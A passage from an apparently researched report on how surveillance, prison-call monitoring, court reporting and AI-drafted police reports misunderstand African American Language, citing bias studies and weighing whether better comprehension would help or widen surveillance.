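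Better comprehension also does not change whom police choose to watch. In 2018 the New York police department's chief of detectives told the city council that 65% of the people in its gang database were Black, 24% were white Hispanic and 10% were Black Hispanic. He said that officers could add someone whose posts involved gang members, if there were other signs such as wearing certain colours. *Recommendations to End Virtual Stop and Frisk Policing on Social Media* (Patton, Darkwa and Anguiano, 2021) compares this kind of monitoring to the department's former practice of stopping and searching mostly Black and Latino pedestrians. Unlike people stopped in the street, most people whose posts are read by an officer never learn of it, so they have little chance to object.

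The practice continues in Boston, where the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, obtained more than 1,000 pages of police documents. A youth violence unit there monitors minors' accounts and instructs officers to watch the relatives and "associates" of gang members even when nobody suspects them of anything. The department's gang database includes people added only for wearing Chicago Bulls clothing or certain brands of sneakers. Boston police began writing a social media policy in February 2022 and hadn't finished it when the Brennan Center published its findings in May 2026.

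### Language models in police and immigration work

There is good evidence that police can now use language models to read social media posts, but much less evidence of how often they do. *How Law Enforcement Is Using Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an article in the police trade press, says the models help officers summarise posts and write scripts that monitor chosen topics. But the sheriff's department it gives as an example uses AI on body-camera footage. *AI for Law Enforcement* (2025), by MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the US government, lists social media monitoring and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) among the police uses of AI. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 tasks that language models could do for police in England and Wales, along with 17 risks, but does not count actual uses.

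Massive Blue has pitched police and border agencies a tool called Overwatch, which goes beyond reading posts and runs AI-generated undercover personas online. 404 Media's *This College Protester Isn't Real, It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reported in April 2025 that the tool hadn't led to any known arrests as of summer 2024.

The largest known plan belongs to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Techdirt's *How ICE’s Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) reported that the agency asked companies in 2025 about running a round-the-clock monitoring programme. Documents that the *Christian Science Monitor* and Berkeley researchers examined in late 2026 describe watching "all social media activities" in real time. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the government has sought contractors to write daily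 summaries of "negative references to ICE". The resulting profiles can include people's locations and deleted messages, according to *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026), so deleting a post may no longer protect people as it did under the Chicago project's MOU. *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that the monitoring has already prompted a legal challenge.

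Wilkins doesn't say whether language models will read the posts, but they very likely will read some, since they can summarise large numbers of posts cheaply and well. The plan isn't aimed at AAL speakers in particular, but it covers everyone's posts, including theirs, and requires deciding which are hostile. No arrest based on a language model's misreading of AAL seems to have come to light yet. That is only mildly reassuring, because a defendant might never learn that a model had picked out the post.

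### Models that see anger in AAL

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of how AAL speakers would fare if agencies used models to look for hostile posts. The researchers tested emotion-recognition models on tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. They scored 2.7 million tweets for AAL features and had people label the emotions in 875 of them, about half with many AAL features and half with few or none. Only African American annotators who spoke AAL decided the correct answers for the tweets with many AAL features.

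The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of tweets without anger that a model labelled angry. For SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, the rate was 25% on tweets with little or no AAL and 60% on tweets with a lot of it. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, made far fewer such mistakes overall, but its rate was 2.8 times as high on the tweets with a lot of AAL, compared with 2.4 times for SpanEmo. It also missed joy four times as often in those tweets.

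Swearing explains some of this. Two of the features the researchers used to measure AAL involve profanity or slurs, so tweets that scored high on AAL were also more likely to contain them. The models' judgements followed those features more closely than the AAL speakers' judgements did. Chang and colleagues had seen the same thing in Chicago, where one of their classifiers labelled a profane post about a dead friend as aggression. Unlike tests on matched pairs of texts, the study therefore can't separate the effect of AAL grammar from the effect of swearing.

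Also, only three annotators were AAL speakers, and one or two of them labelled each AAL tweet, while the other tweets had more annotators on average. Another AAL speaker might have called some of the supposed false positives angry. But the AAL speakers generally saw more anger in the tweets than the other annotators did, so the gap isn't because they were reluctant to call a tweet angry.

The errors could also add up across a city. When Dorn and colleagues ran four models on the full collection, neighbourhoods with a larger share of Black residents had higher rates of predicted anger (a correlation of 0.27), and those with a larger share of white residents had lower rates (−0.51). Nobody checked the labels at this scale, so some of the pattern could reflect real differences in what people were tweeting about. A police department that used these models to map "anger" and decide where to send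 officers would still send them disproportionately to Black neighbourhoods, partly because of errors already found in the smaller test.

Here, better comprehension would help the people under surveillance, since it would remove false suspicion without giving police a new way to find anyone. Extra training on more varied text didn't help much, however. Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini trained further on oral histories and community writing, still mislabeled AAL tweets as angry 2.6 times as often as other tweets.

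## Automated monitoring of prison phone calls

Phone calls are more private than the social media posts that police monitor, and American prisons and jails routinely record inmates' calls. For years, staff had no time to listen to most of the recordings. A retired warden quoted in *US prisons and jails using AI to mass-monitor millions of inmate calls* (Francescani, 2019) said that his staff checked a very small percentage, usually after a crime.

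Software can now transcribe and search all prison phone calls. The best-documented product is Verus, which LEO Technologies began marketing in 2017. The company was founded by former police officers. Securus, one of the two largest prison phone companies, sells similar tools.

### From a recording to an investigator

LeoTech's *Verus AI*, the company's product page, and LEO Technologies' *LeoTech FactSheet*, a defence of the product from 2020, describe the main steps:

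1. The prison's phone company records the call, after a message tells both people that it may be monitored.
2. Verus collects the recording and sends it to Amazon Transcribe, a general-purpose speech-recognition service, which returns text.
3. Verus searches the text for words and phrases that investigators have chosen. Newer versions also use language models to summarise calls and to search by meaning.
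4. A person reviews the flagged calls. LEO Technologies has employed retired police officers to do this inside its customers' agencies.
5. The reviewer passes anything important to jail staff, police or prosecutors.

In a 2017 case, a man under arrest in Birmingham, Alabama, phoned relatives, asked them to fetch a locked camera case from his impounded car and gave them the code to the lock. Verus flagged the call, and police got a warrant, reached the car before the family and found cocaine and heroin. Understanding the call took no special knowledge of slang or AAL.

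Securus' *Word Alert* describes a similar process, in which software transcribes calls and alerts investigators to keywords. Securus has also trained its own models on recorded calls. It trained one of them on seven years of calls from Texas prisons, MIT Technology Review reported in 2025.

### Scale, cost and the people on the line

Verus had scanned close to 300 million minutes of calls by February 2022, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation's *U.S. prisoner surveillance tech faces crackdown calls* (2022). By May 2026 the company's total was 4.2 billion minutes, from more than 250 facilities, according to Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract*. The article also reports the company's largest known deal, with the Federal Bureau of Prisons, which runs 120 institutions.

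Smaller agencies are also buying AI monitoring. The New Orleans jail plans to use it on calls, according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026). The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* reports that the big phone companies now include AI monitoring in their service by default, so a jail may get it without choosing it.

Automated monitoring is cheap enough to use on every call. LeoTech's *Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR) Contract* sets the price at 5 cents a minute, or 75 cents for a 15-minute call. Officials in Suffolk County, New York, an early customer, considered making prisoners pay for the monitoring but decided against it.

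Many of the people on these calls haven't been convicted. Jails mostly hold people awaiting trial, often because they can't afford bail. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prisoners' advocacy group Worth Rises, objects that someone who can pay bail can discuss the same case with their family in private. The calls also record family members, and an add-on called Verus ID, which costs $5,000 per user per year, shows investigators the name, address history, vehicles and associates of the person who answered.

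Black people are overrepresented among US prisoners, so AAL speakers and their relatives probably account for a large share of the calls, though nobody seems to have measured that share.

Very few monitored calls produce useful intelligence. County documents cited in *AI surveillance takes U.S. prisons by storm* (Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski) show that Suffolk monitored more than 2.5 million calls between April 2019 and May 2020 and produced 96 "actionable intelligence reports", or about one for every 26,000 calls. This ratio doesn't show that the system failed, since a single report might prevent a murder, but almost all of the loss of privacy fell on people whose calls were of no use to investigators.

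### Calls to lawyers

Conversations between prisoners and their lawyers are legally privileged, and LEO Technologies says that Verus can't access them because prisoners register their lawyers' numbers with the phone service. This protects a call only if the lawyer's number is registered and the phone company's system keeps Verus from accessing calls to it.

The protection appears to have failed in some places. EPIC (2022), a privacy group, said that AI surveillance in New York's prisons and jails had illegally recorded and transcribed privileged calls, though it didn't say which company's software was responsible. Securus has faced lawsuits in several states over recorded lawyer calls. It settled some of them and denies recording such calls on purpose. It also says it acts immediately to delete "inadvertent" recordings, but deletion is less useful if an investigator has already read the transcript.

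A search can also intrude on someone's defence when no lawyer is on the line. Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski found that authorities had used Verus to scan calls for the Spanish word for "lawyer". That search would tend to pick out people telling their families about their cases.

### Identifying people by voice

In 2020 LEO Technologies defended Verus by saying that it was neither voice-recognition software nor "a biometrics-based tool". In July 2026 the company began selling Verus Voice AI, which identifies people by their voices. Its official purpose is to catch prisoners who make calls with someone else's PIN, according to Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (2026). The company promises that qualified staff will review each match before anyone acts on it.

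Its other marketing describes a much broader tool. According to The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call*, the company invites investigators on its product page to upload any voice sample and search every conversation for it. On another page, it offers to identify speakers "even when they don't want to be identified". The company hasn't said whether it keeps the voices of people outside the prison, or how long it keeps any voice.

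Securus has sold voice identification for over a decade. At one Texas jail, reporters watched a sergeant review matches that the Securus system had scored at 83, 79, 55 and 45 percent. He accepted that defence lawyers could challenge such evidence but sent the recordings to prosecutors. Weak matches can therefore reach prosecutors even after human review.

Immigration authorities want the same ability. *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers* (Kimery, 2026) describes a planned system that would combine voice matching with video analysis and detention records. *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that the system would build voice profiles from calls already in the agency's archives, including profiles of the people who answered. When a potential contractor asked how long the agency would keep the profiles, it replied that it hadn't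 specified a period.

Software can match voices without understanding what anyone says. If poor comprehension of AAL ever gave speakers some accidental privacy, voice matching removes part of it.

### What is known about accuracy on AAL

LEO Technologies advertises accurate transcription "across languages and dialects", and LeoTech's home page lists "Automatic slang/dialect understanding" as a feature. Neither page gives an accuracy figure. No published test appears to show how accurately Verus or the Securus tools handle AAL. The 2020 fact sheet mentions that University of Southern California researchers had access to Verus to study its effectiveness, but reports no results.

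The nearest evidence comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division. Its *Amazon Transcribe* (2024) reports a test of the transcription service on natural speech from 65 groups, which Amazon defined by age, ancestry, gender and regional dialect. Word accuracy, measured by F1, was at least 92% for every group. This is somewhat reassuring, but the document doesn't mention AAL, and a group defined by ancestry will include many people who don't speak it. Even at 92% accuracy, roughly one word in 12 is wrong or missing.

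An independent test published in 2020 was much less favourable. It ran systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers from five US cities. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Those systems are now old and the recordings weren't phone calls, so today's gap on prison calls could be much smaller, but poor phone lines could make it larger than Amazon's own figures suggest.

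The current version of AWS's *Amazon Transcribe* (2026) advises customers to test the service on their own audio and warns them not to use transcripts as the sole basis for consequential decisions. Prisons could run such a test fairly cheaply by paying AAL speakers to transcribe a few hundred calls and comparing their transcripts with the service's. No prison has published findings from such a test.

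Some people who build these tools acknowledge errors. In *Can Machines Listen to You?*, McBryde, a Michigan prosecutor who developed his own software for searching jail calls, lists its remaining limits as audio quality, "obscure slang" and "poor articulation of the speaker". The last description is worrying because software that handles a dialect badly can make a clear speaker seem inarticulate.

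### How vendors learn local speech

The vendors don't depend on academic datasets for slang. LEO Technologies' embedded investigators add words and phrases from their own region, and customers update the list as usage changes. "We've taught the system how to speak inmate," a company executive said. According to officials Francescani interviewed, an AK-47 is a "stick" in Alabama prisons and a "chopper" or "mower" elsewhere. Some prisoners call synthetic marijuana "no show" because it doesn't show up on a drug test.

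The company also has software that suggests new terms. According to a patent examiner's account reproduced in Prosecution Insights' *Automated Slang, Synonym and Mistranscription Detection Apparatuses, Methods and Systems* (2026), the software converts words from prisoners' transcripts into word embeddings and trains a language model on them. When an investigator searches for a word, the model suggests synonyms, slang, misspellings and likely transcription errors, then receives feedback on which suggestions the investigator chose.

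The model's suggested search terms could partly make up for poor transcription of AAL. If Amazon's software repeatedly mistranscribes a word in the same way, the wrong version will keep appearing in similar contexts, and the model can suggest it as another search term. The investigator then finds the call even though the transcript is still wrong. The patent office rejected the application in 2026 because the method would have been obvious from earlier published work. This suggests that competitors could build something similar without much difficulty.

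GTL (now ViaPath), the other large prison phone company, holds a patent that describes matching calls against a database of prison, gang and drug slang. The digital-rights group EFF, which examined the patent, cautions that a patent doesn't prove that a product exists.

In 2025, the federal prison system requested software that could handle slang and regional dialects, according to the summary in HigherGov's *DOJ* listing. A military prison in Kansas with about 650 inmates also wants AI that can spot when prisoners start using a new slang term for drugs or a crime, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon exploring AI to monitor military inmates’ phone calls* (2026).

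Most of this is knowledge of prison slang, which is different from AAL. Prisoners of every race use slang, and a list that defines "stick" doesn't help interpret "She BIN married". The retired officers who supply the words may know many local drug names but little about AAL grammar.

### What a researcher's dataset would add

A small text collection would probably do little to help a vendor find slang. The AAL texts that Deas and colleagues restricted total 5,632 words, less than 40 minutes of talk at an ordinary speaking rate, while LEO Technologies has processed 4.2 billion minutes. The company's recordings are also local, recent, and from the same phone lines it wants to monitor. In the Chicago project, only text from the monitored group improved the classifier.

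The archives may lack reliable labels, because a recording doesn't come with a correct transcript or an AAL speaker's explanation of what the caller meant. A carefully transcribed dataset could save a vendor some work and help it measure its errors. But a company with a $106 million contract could also hire AAL speakers to label its own calls, so the dataset would mainly save it time and money.

Research data is more likely to improve prison monitoring indirectly, through Amazon. LEO Technologies buys transcription from Amazon, so a dataset that helped Amazon improve its speech recogniser would improve Verus even if LEO Technologies never saw the data. The dataset would also help patients, since researchers have tested the same Amazon service on recorded medical visits. A rule that kept the dataset away from prison vendors wouldn't stop it from improving Verus unless the rule also covered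 models trained on the data and the services that use those models.

Nobody outside the companies seems to know how much of their archives is AAL, how many calls have corrected transcripts, or which contracts allow training on the recordings, all of which affect how much another dataset would add. Amazon's 2024 document says customers can opt out of having their content used for training. If LEO Technologies hasn't opted out, prison calls may already be helping to train Amazon's recogniser.

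### The case for monitoring

Some prisoners use the phone to threaten witnesses or harass victims of domestic violence, and Securus cited both when it defended its voice identification in 2019. Verus also helped in the case of Kamille McKinney, a three-year-old who was abducted from a birthday party. Acting on a lead from witnesses, investigators set an alert for the word "candy" and found a call that indicated a suspect had bought candy before the kidnapping. According to LEO Technologies, this led to a murder charge and the discovery of the child's body.

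Suicide prevention may be the strongest argument for monitoring, because the person under surveillance benefits. LEO Technologies says that Verus was involved in 88 suicide-prevention incidents in 2019. Suffolk's undersheriff said that it had helped prevent 86 suicides. A county jail would normally expect far fewer than 86 suicides in a few years, so his figure presumably counts calls that led staff to intervene. Some of those interventions may well have saved lives. Better comprehension of AAL would help, since the system is more likely to miss a prisoner whose words it transcribes wrongly.

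US courts have given prisons wide but limited scope to monitor calls for safety and to fight crime, and both people on a call hear a warning first. In Calhoun County, Alabama, authorities used Verus to find prisoners who praised the jail's cleanliness, hoping to fend off lawsuits over conditions. Stephanie Krent, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, said that protecting the reputations of a jail's managers isn't a legitimate reason to monitor calls.

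LEO Technologies' claim that Verus ignores identity is weaker. According to the 2020 fact sheet, the software analyses only words, and investigators can search by a prisoner's name but not by race. That prevents the crudest kind of profiling, but an investigator who searches for expressions common among Black speakers will still mostly find Black speakers. Transcription errors could also affect AAL speakers more often without anyone entering race into the system. Since July 2026, the company has also been selling a product designed solely to identify who is speaking.

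### Would better comprehension mean fewer false alarms?

The answer depends on whether the improvement is in transcription or interpretation. Suppose that people say "stick" in 1,000 calls, and that in 20 of them it means a gun. The table compares a system that transcribes the word correctly 65% of the time with one that manages 90%. The last row adds a model that interprets the word in context, which discards nine in ten of the innocent calls and wrongly discards one in ten of the calls about guns. (All these figures are invented.)

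| System | Gun calls flagged | Innocent calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, 65% of mentions transcribed correctly | 13 | 637 |
| Keyword search, 90% transcribed correctly | 18 | 882 |
| 90% transcribed correctly, then interpreted in context | 16 | 88 |

Better transcription alone finds more of the calls about guns, but it flags 245 more innocent ones, because most people who say "stick" mean an actual stick. It would also remove some false alarms that the table leaves out, where the software mistranscribes another word as "stick". Interpreting what callers mean greatly reduces the number of innocent calls that someone reviews. Interpretation is also needed for "mara", a word that Suffolk officials searched for, because it can mean a gang or just a group of friends, and a perfect transcript doesn't show which one the caller meant.

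The reduction may not last, because staff time has been the main limit on monitoring. In the first row, reviewers check 650 calls for one word. In the last row they check 104, so they could cover six such words in the same time. They would find about 97 relevant calls instead of 13, and still review about 530 innocent ones. The Texas contract charges by the minute of audio, so extra search terms don't raise the software bill.

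Suffolk's use of Verus broadened in this way. The sheriff's office asked for federal money to fight gangs and violent crime, but later used the system against benefit fraud and contraband phones. So if language models understood African American Language better, each search would probably produce fewer false alarms, but prisons would probably run more searches. The effect on innocent callers' privacy would depend on whether anyone limited what staff could search for.

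Some alerts are harmful even when the software interprets the call correctly, and better comprehension would only make those calls easier to find. In Suffolk, Verus flagged a call in which a prisoner told his father that the jail was covering up a COVID-19 outbreak and talked about contacting the media. A report on the call went to nearly a dozen jail staff and LEO Technologies employees.

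## Court transcripts and police reports that get speakers wrong

The justice system acts on speech it has misunderstood, and the mistakes can make an innocent remark sound like a crime. This is the strongest argument against keeping police and prison software bad at AAL, which people who worry about surveillance might want because the software would then miss some of what speakers say.

*Dialectal Due Process* (2023), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes another error in the police transcript of the 2015 jail call that contHains the phrase "fit to be admitted". The suspect said "He come tell (me) bout I'm gonna take the TV", where "come tell me 'bout" introduces somebody else's words. Police wrote "??? I'm gonna take the TV". They left out the words that showed the suspect was quoting someone and kept the part that sounds like a plan to steal. Police were already listening to this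 call, so understanding it properly could only have helped the suspect.

### Philadelphia's court reporters

Court reporters write the official record of a trial. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested 27 of them, about a third of the official pool in Philadelphia. All 27 had to be certified as 95% accurate, but the test relies mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges.

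Jones and Kalbfeld describe the method in a blog post, also called *Testifying While Black*. Nine native AAL speakers from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City recorded 83 sentences from real speech that together covered 13 features of AAL. The court reporters heard each sentence twice, loudly and clearly, followed by ten seconds of silence. They wrote down what they heard and then paraphrased it in "classroom English", although paraphrasing isn't part of their job.

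On average, the court reporters transcribed 82.9% of the words correctly but only 59.5% of the sentences. The best reporter got 77% of sentences right and the worst got 18%. In 31% of sentences, the errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where they did it. The reporters understood even less, paraphrasing only 33% of the sentences correctly.

Most of these errors were substantial. The reporters got 17.1% of all words wrong, and 40.5% of sentences had a mistake. If the sentences with mistakes were about as long as the others, roughly two in five of the words in them were wrong. The table gives four examples, including one from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) about a police officer's partner.

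| What the speaker said | Meaning in WME | What a court reporter wrote |
|---|---|---|
| He don't be in that neighborhood | He isn't usually in that neighborhood | We going to be in this neighborhood |
| That cop partner been got transferred | That officer's partner was transferred long ago | That cop partner, Ben, got transferred |
| He a delivery man | He's a delivery man | He's Larry, man |
| He don't eat meat | He doesn't eat meat | He's bindling me |

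The first error reverses the meaning. A witness who says that a man isn't usually in a neighbourhood may be helping to clear him, but in the transcript the witness seems to say that they and others are going there. A lawyer might query "bindling" because it is obvious nonsense, but nothing in the first mistranscribed sentence would prompt anyone to check it.

The test was harder than a real trial in some ways and easier in others. The researchers chose sentences for their AAL features and played them without context, so a transcript of a typical witness's testimony would probably contain fewer errors. Some speakers also came from outside Philadelphia, which may have made their accents less familiar to the reporters. But the reporters said the recordings were clearer than what they hear in court, and they had more time than they needed.

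A more basic limitation is that the headline figures compare the reporters with their certification standard, rather than with their own work on WME. *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English* (Walker, 2026) compared how well the private transcription services that lawyers and courts use transcribe AAL and standard English. Both the human transcribers and the AI made more mistakes on AAL, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in ways that would matter legally. Replacing court reporters with software therefore wouldn't solve the problem on its own.

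Hiring more Black court reporters might not solve the problem. Black reporters didn't do significantly better overall, and some told the researchers that they "don't speak like that". But one white reporter got the stressed "been" right every time, which suggests that people can learn features like this. All the reporters said they wanted to improve.

### Why the mistakes last

Lawyers and judges usually correct obvious errors, such as a statement attributed to the wrong speaker, during the trial. Alger (2021), in *More Than What Meets the Ear*, points out that subtler errors are likely to survive because nobody notices them. Appeal courts then rely on the written record and have no independent way to check what a witness said.

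Some changes are deliberate, because lawyers and judges expect court reporters to "clean up" speech that seems ungrammatical. A reporter may change "he be running" to "he is running" to make the transcript more readable, but the change loses the habitual meaning of "be". Someone reading the transcript later can't tell that the witness said "be".

### Two disputed statements

In *United States v. Arnold* (2007), a federal appeals court considered whether prosecutors could use a recorded statement by Tamica Gordon as evidence that Joseph Arnold had a gun. The majority heard "I guess he's fixing to shoot me" and admitted it. Judge Moore, who dissented, heard "he finna shoot me". She argued that without "is" or "was" the tense was "sheer guesswork", so Gordon might have been talking about the past.

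*Dialectal Due Process* explains that AAL speakers can drop "is" but not "was" in a sentence like Gordon's, so she must have meant that Arnold was about to shoot her. The judge's misreading was in the dissent, so it didn't affect the result, although Jones and Kalbfeld say that it decided the appeal. If it had, it would have helped Arnold and hurt Gordon, who thought he was going to kill her. Better comprehension helps whoever told the truth in AAL, including prosecution witnesses in some cases.

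A better-known case involved a suspect's right to a lawyer. During a police interview about alleged sexual misconduct with minors, Warren Demesme said "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". Police kept questioning him without providing one, and he confessed. "Dog" is a form of address, like "man", but the prosecution's transcript had no comma before it. The Louisiana Supreme Court refused to hear his case. In a separate opinion, *State of Louisiana v. Warren Demesme*, Justice Crichton (2017) called the statement an "ambiguous and equivocal reference to a 'lawyer dog'".

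Demesme began with "if y'all think I did it", and Crichton compared his words to "maybe I should talk to a lawyer", which the US Supreme Court had held to be too uncertain to count as a request. Crichton didn't explain what the ambiguity was, or say that he thought Demesme was asking for a dog. He might have reached the same result if the transcript had included a comma. If so, the obstacle was a legal rule that favours blunt requests, and better comprehension of AAL wouldn't have removed it.

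A court can have someone's exact words and still misunderstand them. In 2021, another federal appeals court considered a Facebook exchange in which someone asked Cedric Wright if he was "tryna get ah glick" (a Glock pistol) and he replied "Yea". The court took this as evidence that he had attempted to trade for the gun. But "tryna" in a question like this often means "want to", so he may have been admitting only to wanting it. *Dialectal Due Process* concedes that a jury could still have found from the other evidence that he had the gun.

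### Police reports drafted by AI

Such mistakes can now enter the record through police reports too. Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police, sells Draft One, which writes the first version of a report. According to EFF, it uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn body camera audio into a narrative. It relies only on what people say, not the video. The draft contains bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in. StateScoop reports that the officer then edits the text, signs a statement that they have checked it, and can paste it into the official report.

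Code Four, a rival that also uses the video, has about 165 agencies as customers, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026). ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) reports that a small but growing number of Michigan departments use such tools.

A drafted report depends on interpretation as well as transcription, because it retells what people said in standard prose. In an invented example, an officer asks a man about a phone, and he says "I BIN had that phone", meaning he has owned it for a long time. A draft that says he "previously had the phone" would suggest it's no longer his. The officer was there and might correct the draft, but an officer who doesn't speak AAL could easily have misunderstood the man in the same way.

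No published test appears to measure how well Draft One or its rivals handle AAL. The ACLU (2024) warned that speech-recognition errors on AAL could end up in reports, but it based this warning on studies of other systems. Axon told Police Magazine that it tests its models for bias before release and had run a double-blind study of bias risks in Draft One. Criminal Legal News reports that customers have found the drafts get worse in noisy places and in longer interviews. These conditions might well make errors on AAL more common too.

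The best general test so far gives little reason to rely on officers' supervisors to catch mistakes. According to SmarterArticles, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2026) gave 80 police reports to 92 experienced reviewers whose job included approving reports. Twenty of the reports had been written with help from Draft One. The reviewers rated those 20 as less accurate, by enough to move an average report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, but they did no better than chance at identifying which reports involved AI. The ratings measured how accurate the reports seemed to experts, not how well they matched the recordings.

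A misread "BIN" produces an ordinary English sentence, so a supervisor has no reason to question it. Other errors are easy to catch. One AI-drafted police report in Heber City, Utah, said that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background.

### What the new disclosure rules would catch

Several states have begun to regulate these reports. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires police to have a policy on generative AI and to put a disclaimer on any report it helped write. California followed with a stricter law, SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers reports that AI drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, according to AW Attorneys' *SB 524*. The law's main requirements are disclosure, a signed statement by the officer, an audit trail, keeping the first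 draft, and limits on how vendors use police data, according to the research organisation CNA (2026). Texas also requires public disclosure. In August 2026, three police departments in Wyoming were testing AI for writing reports and examining evidence, but no law there specifically requires police to disclose its use or keep the original draft.

A disclaimer warns a defence lawyer that the report may contain AI errors but doesn't show where they are. California's rules are more useful for AAL speakers because a lawyer can compare the first draft with the final report and see what the officer changed. But if the software misrepresented what the speaker said and the officer didn't notice, both versions will contain the error, and someone who understands AAL will have to listen to the recording to find it. Requiring reports to quote every important statement word for word, with its timestamp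 in the footage, would be a simple extra safeguard.

### Using body-camera footage to check on officers

*Language from Police Body Camera Footage Shows Racial Disparities in Officer Respect* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2017) used transcripts of 981 traffic stops in Oakland, California, to study how officers speak to drivers. People rated a sample of the officers' remarks for respect, and a model trained on those ratings scored the rest. Officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white ones, even after the analysis accounted for the officer's race, the seriousness of the offence, the location and the outcome of the stop.

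That study used human transcripts, which are too expensive for the millions of hours of footage that nobody reviews. Field, Verma and colleagues (2023) tried to automate transcription in *Developing Speech Processing Pipelines for Police Accountability*. Extra training on traffic stops lowered their speech recogniser's word error rate (WER) to 12–13% for officers, but the rate was 44–49% for the people they stopped. Dialect may explain some of this difference, but the officer is also wearing the microphone, while the driver is inside a car.

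Measuring an officer's politeness mostly requires understanding the officer, so this kind of oversight can go ahead without much progress on AAL. But checking whether an officer ignored a request for a lawyer, or a plea that someone couldn't breathe, requires an accurate transcript of both sides. At the error rates that Field and colleagues found, the software would often miss the civilian's request or plea. Better comprehension of AAL would help, provided the police department lets outsiders search the footage.

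### When the listener understands and still judges

Understanding AAL doesn't stop people from being prejudiced against those who speak it. Rachel Jeantel testified for nearly six hours in the trial over Trayvon Martin's death. One juror later said she didn't find Jeantel credible, and that Jeantel had often used phrases she had never heard. King and Rickford (2023), in *Language on Trial*, report that the jury disregarded Jeantel's testimony during more than 16 hours of deliberation. They also say it's unclear how much of such reactions is real misunderstanding and how much is bias. In a 2019 experiment they cite, jurors considered AAL-speaking defendants and defence witnesses less credible and less educated, and returned more guilty verdicts.

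In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested language models for the same bias. They adapted the matched-guise test, in which people judge a speaker from recordings in different dialects. They gave models a text in AAL or standard English, without mentioning race, and measured the probability the models assigned to different words describing its author. Models associated the AAL texts with more negative traits, even when the standard English texts meant the same thing.

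In a simulated trial where a text was the only evidence about the defendant, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in AAL and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of AAL cases and 22.8% of standard English cases. The absolute rates mean very little, since nobody should convict a person based on an unrelated text. Misunderstanding can't excuse the gap, because even a perfect understanding of the text would provide no information about the crime.

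Those models are now old, and some newer evidence concerns character judgements rather than verdicts. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intended meaning. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, and tended to rate AAL tweets as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and as more aggressive. The gap was larger when a model saw both versions together. This could matter when police ask a model to compare an officer's account in standard English with a suspect's account in AAL.

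Kondapally and colleagues also found that the bias got worse when they told the models which dialect each tweet was in, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that models were more positive about African Americans when race was explicit. Dialect doesn't always make a model less helpful. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two small open models refused fewer requests when the wording imitated AAL than when the user said he was Black. Neither this study nor Kondapally's tested the strongest models available in late 2026, so the size of the problem in those models is uncertain.

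Developers can try to reduce a model's prejudice directly. Kondapally and colleagues trained a model to give the AAL version of a tweet the same score as its standard version. This narrowed the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it compared them side by side. The training required matched pairs of texts, but it aimed for equal scores and didn't teach the model anything new about what AAL speakers mean.

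### What better comprehension would fix

Better comprehension would correct errors like the quotation about the TV and the officer called Ben. Courts could keep their reporters and also run a good speech recogniser on the audio of a trial, find the sentences where its output differs from the official transcript, and pay an AAL speaker to listen to those. This requires a recording, and for older trials without one, there may be no way to recover what a witness said.

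Better understanding of African American Language wouldn't change the legal test for requesting a lawyer, or remove a juror's or a model's prejudice. The useful remedies for these problems are changes to the law, better jury instructions and tests for dialect prejudice.

Misunderstanding AAL harms its speakers, but understanding it better could increase surveillance in some settings. Court reporters already write down everything a witness says, so better comprehension would make the record more accurate without adding anyone to it. With prison calls and social media posts, it could also lead police to search more people's words. Body-camera footage brings both the benefit and the risk. A more accurate draft report helps the person it describes, but Code Four also sells a product that lets detectives query a single collection of body-camera footage, phone data and jail records, which better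 comprehension would make easier to search.

Who benefits also depends on who can use the tools. Police departments are already buying them, while a defence lawyer may have neither the software nor the money to hire a linguist. If a court gave both sides the recording and the same transcription software, the defence could find a sentence where the suspect was quoting someone else.

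## Speech recognition in recorded visits with patients

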